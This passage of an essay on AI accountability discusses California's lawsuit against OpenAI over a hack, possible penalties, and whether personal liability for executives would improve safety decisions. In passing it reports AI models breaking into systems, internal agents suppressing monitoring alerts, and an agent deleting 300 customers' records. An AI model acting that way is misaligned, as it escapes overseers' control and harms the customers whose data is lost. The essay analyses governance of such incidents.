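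California also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the penalties for 80 incidents and two defendants would total $400,000, slightly more than the top salary Anthropic advertised for a launch manager. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement. Either way, the order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, because it would give a judge continuing power over how the company tests its models.

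OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (the full statement is in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, which is hard to reconcile with the state's claim that it stonewalled the investigation. OpenAI is right that other developers have found the problem, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models, but this is a better argument for suing more companies than for dropping the case.

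The state sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties it may identify later, but named no executive. So far it alleges that a company lacked oversight without saying who should have provided it. By contrast, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June over harm to ChatGPT's users, lists Sam Altman as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. Florida accuses him and the company of ignoring safety warnings. Those claims are also unproven, and because they concern a consumer product, they may not settle much about an executive's liability for a dangerous internal test.

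### Would personal liability improve decisions?

The argument for personal liability is that an accident can cause more harm to others than the company can lose, because bankruptcy limits the company's losses. A fine or a ban can still hurt the executive who approved the agent. The executive could never pay for the damage, but the penalty only has to be large enough to make them prefer another week of testing.

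Some good historical evidence links greater personal liability to less concealment of losses. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New marriage laws had protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors, but only for couples who married after the law changed, so otherwise similar bankers had different amounts to lose. Banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. They were also more likely to keep renewing bad loans, which conceals losses.

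A nineteenth-century banker knew roughly what a bad loan looked like, and his liability depended on how much money the bank lost. Someone approving an AI agent, however, may be unable to tell a one-in-a-million risk from one 30 times as high. Punishing that person for a bad outcome would mostly mean punishing them for bad luck, and careful people might refuse the job.

Modern evidence is more limited. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the Senior Managers Regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on people's behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working, so their answers are weak evidence.

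Critics who expect accountability to produce paperwork are partly right. American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports personally since 2002, and many now collect signed certificates from the managers below them, who collect their own from the people below them. Some paperwork is useful, including acceptance records, but it becomes a problem when people write it to protect themselves in a future court case. A memo with 90 caveats can protect its author while making it easy to miss the one that should have stopped the launch.

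Concealment is the more serious worry. OpenAI's training guidelines call for a written dissent and an independent estimate of the risk, both of which a hostile lawyer would want to find. According to Associated Press, California's complaint already cites OpenAI's own October report that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and the company's later research on how models become harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have been safer publishing less. Liability that depends on what executives knew also gives them a reason not to ask questions.

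Since the 1970s, American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days have usually avoided a penalty for them. They send the reports to NASA rather than to the regulator that could punish them. The protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI could protect executives who promptly report an incident and can show what evidence they relied on. Executives would still face personal penalties for hiding evidence, misleading the board or skipping an agreed test.

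Under that rule, the executive whose agent deleted 300 customers' records would owe nothing if they had trusted a restore test that turned out to cover only half the database. An executive who knew the test was incomplete and approved the agent without telling anyone could lose a good deal of money and the right to hold a similar job.
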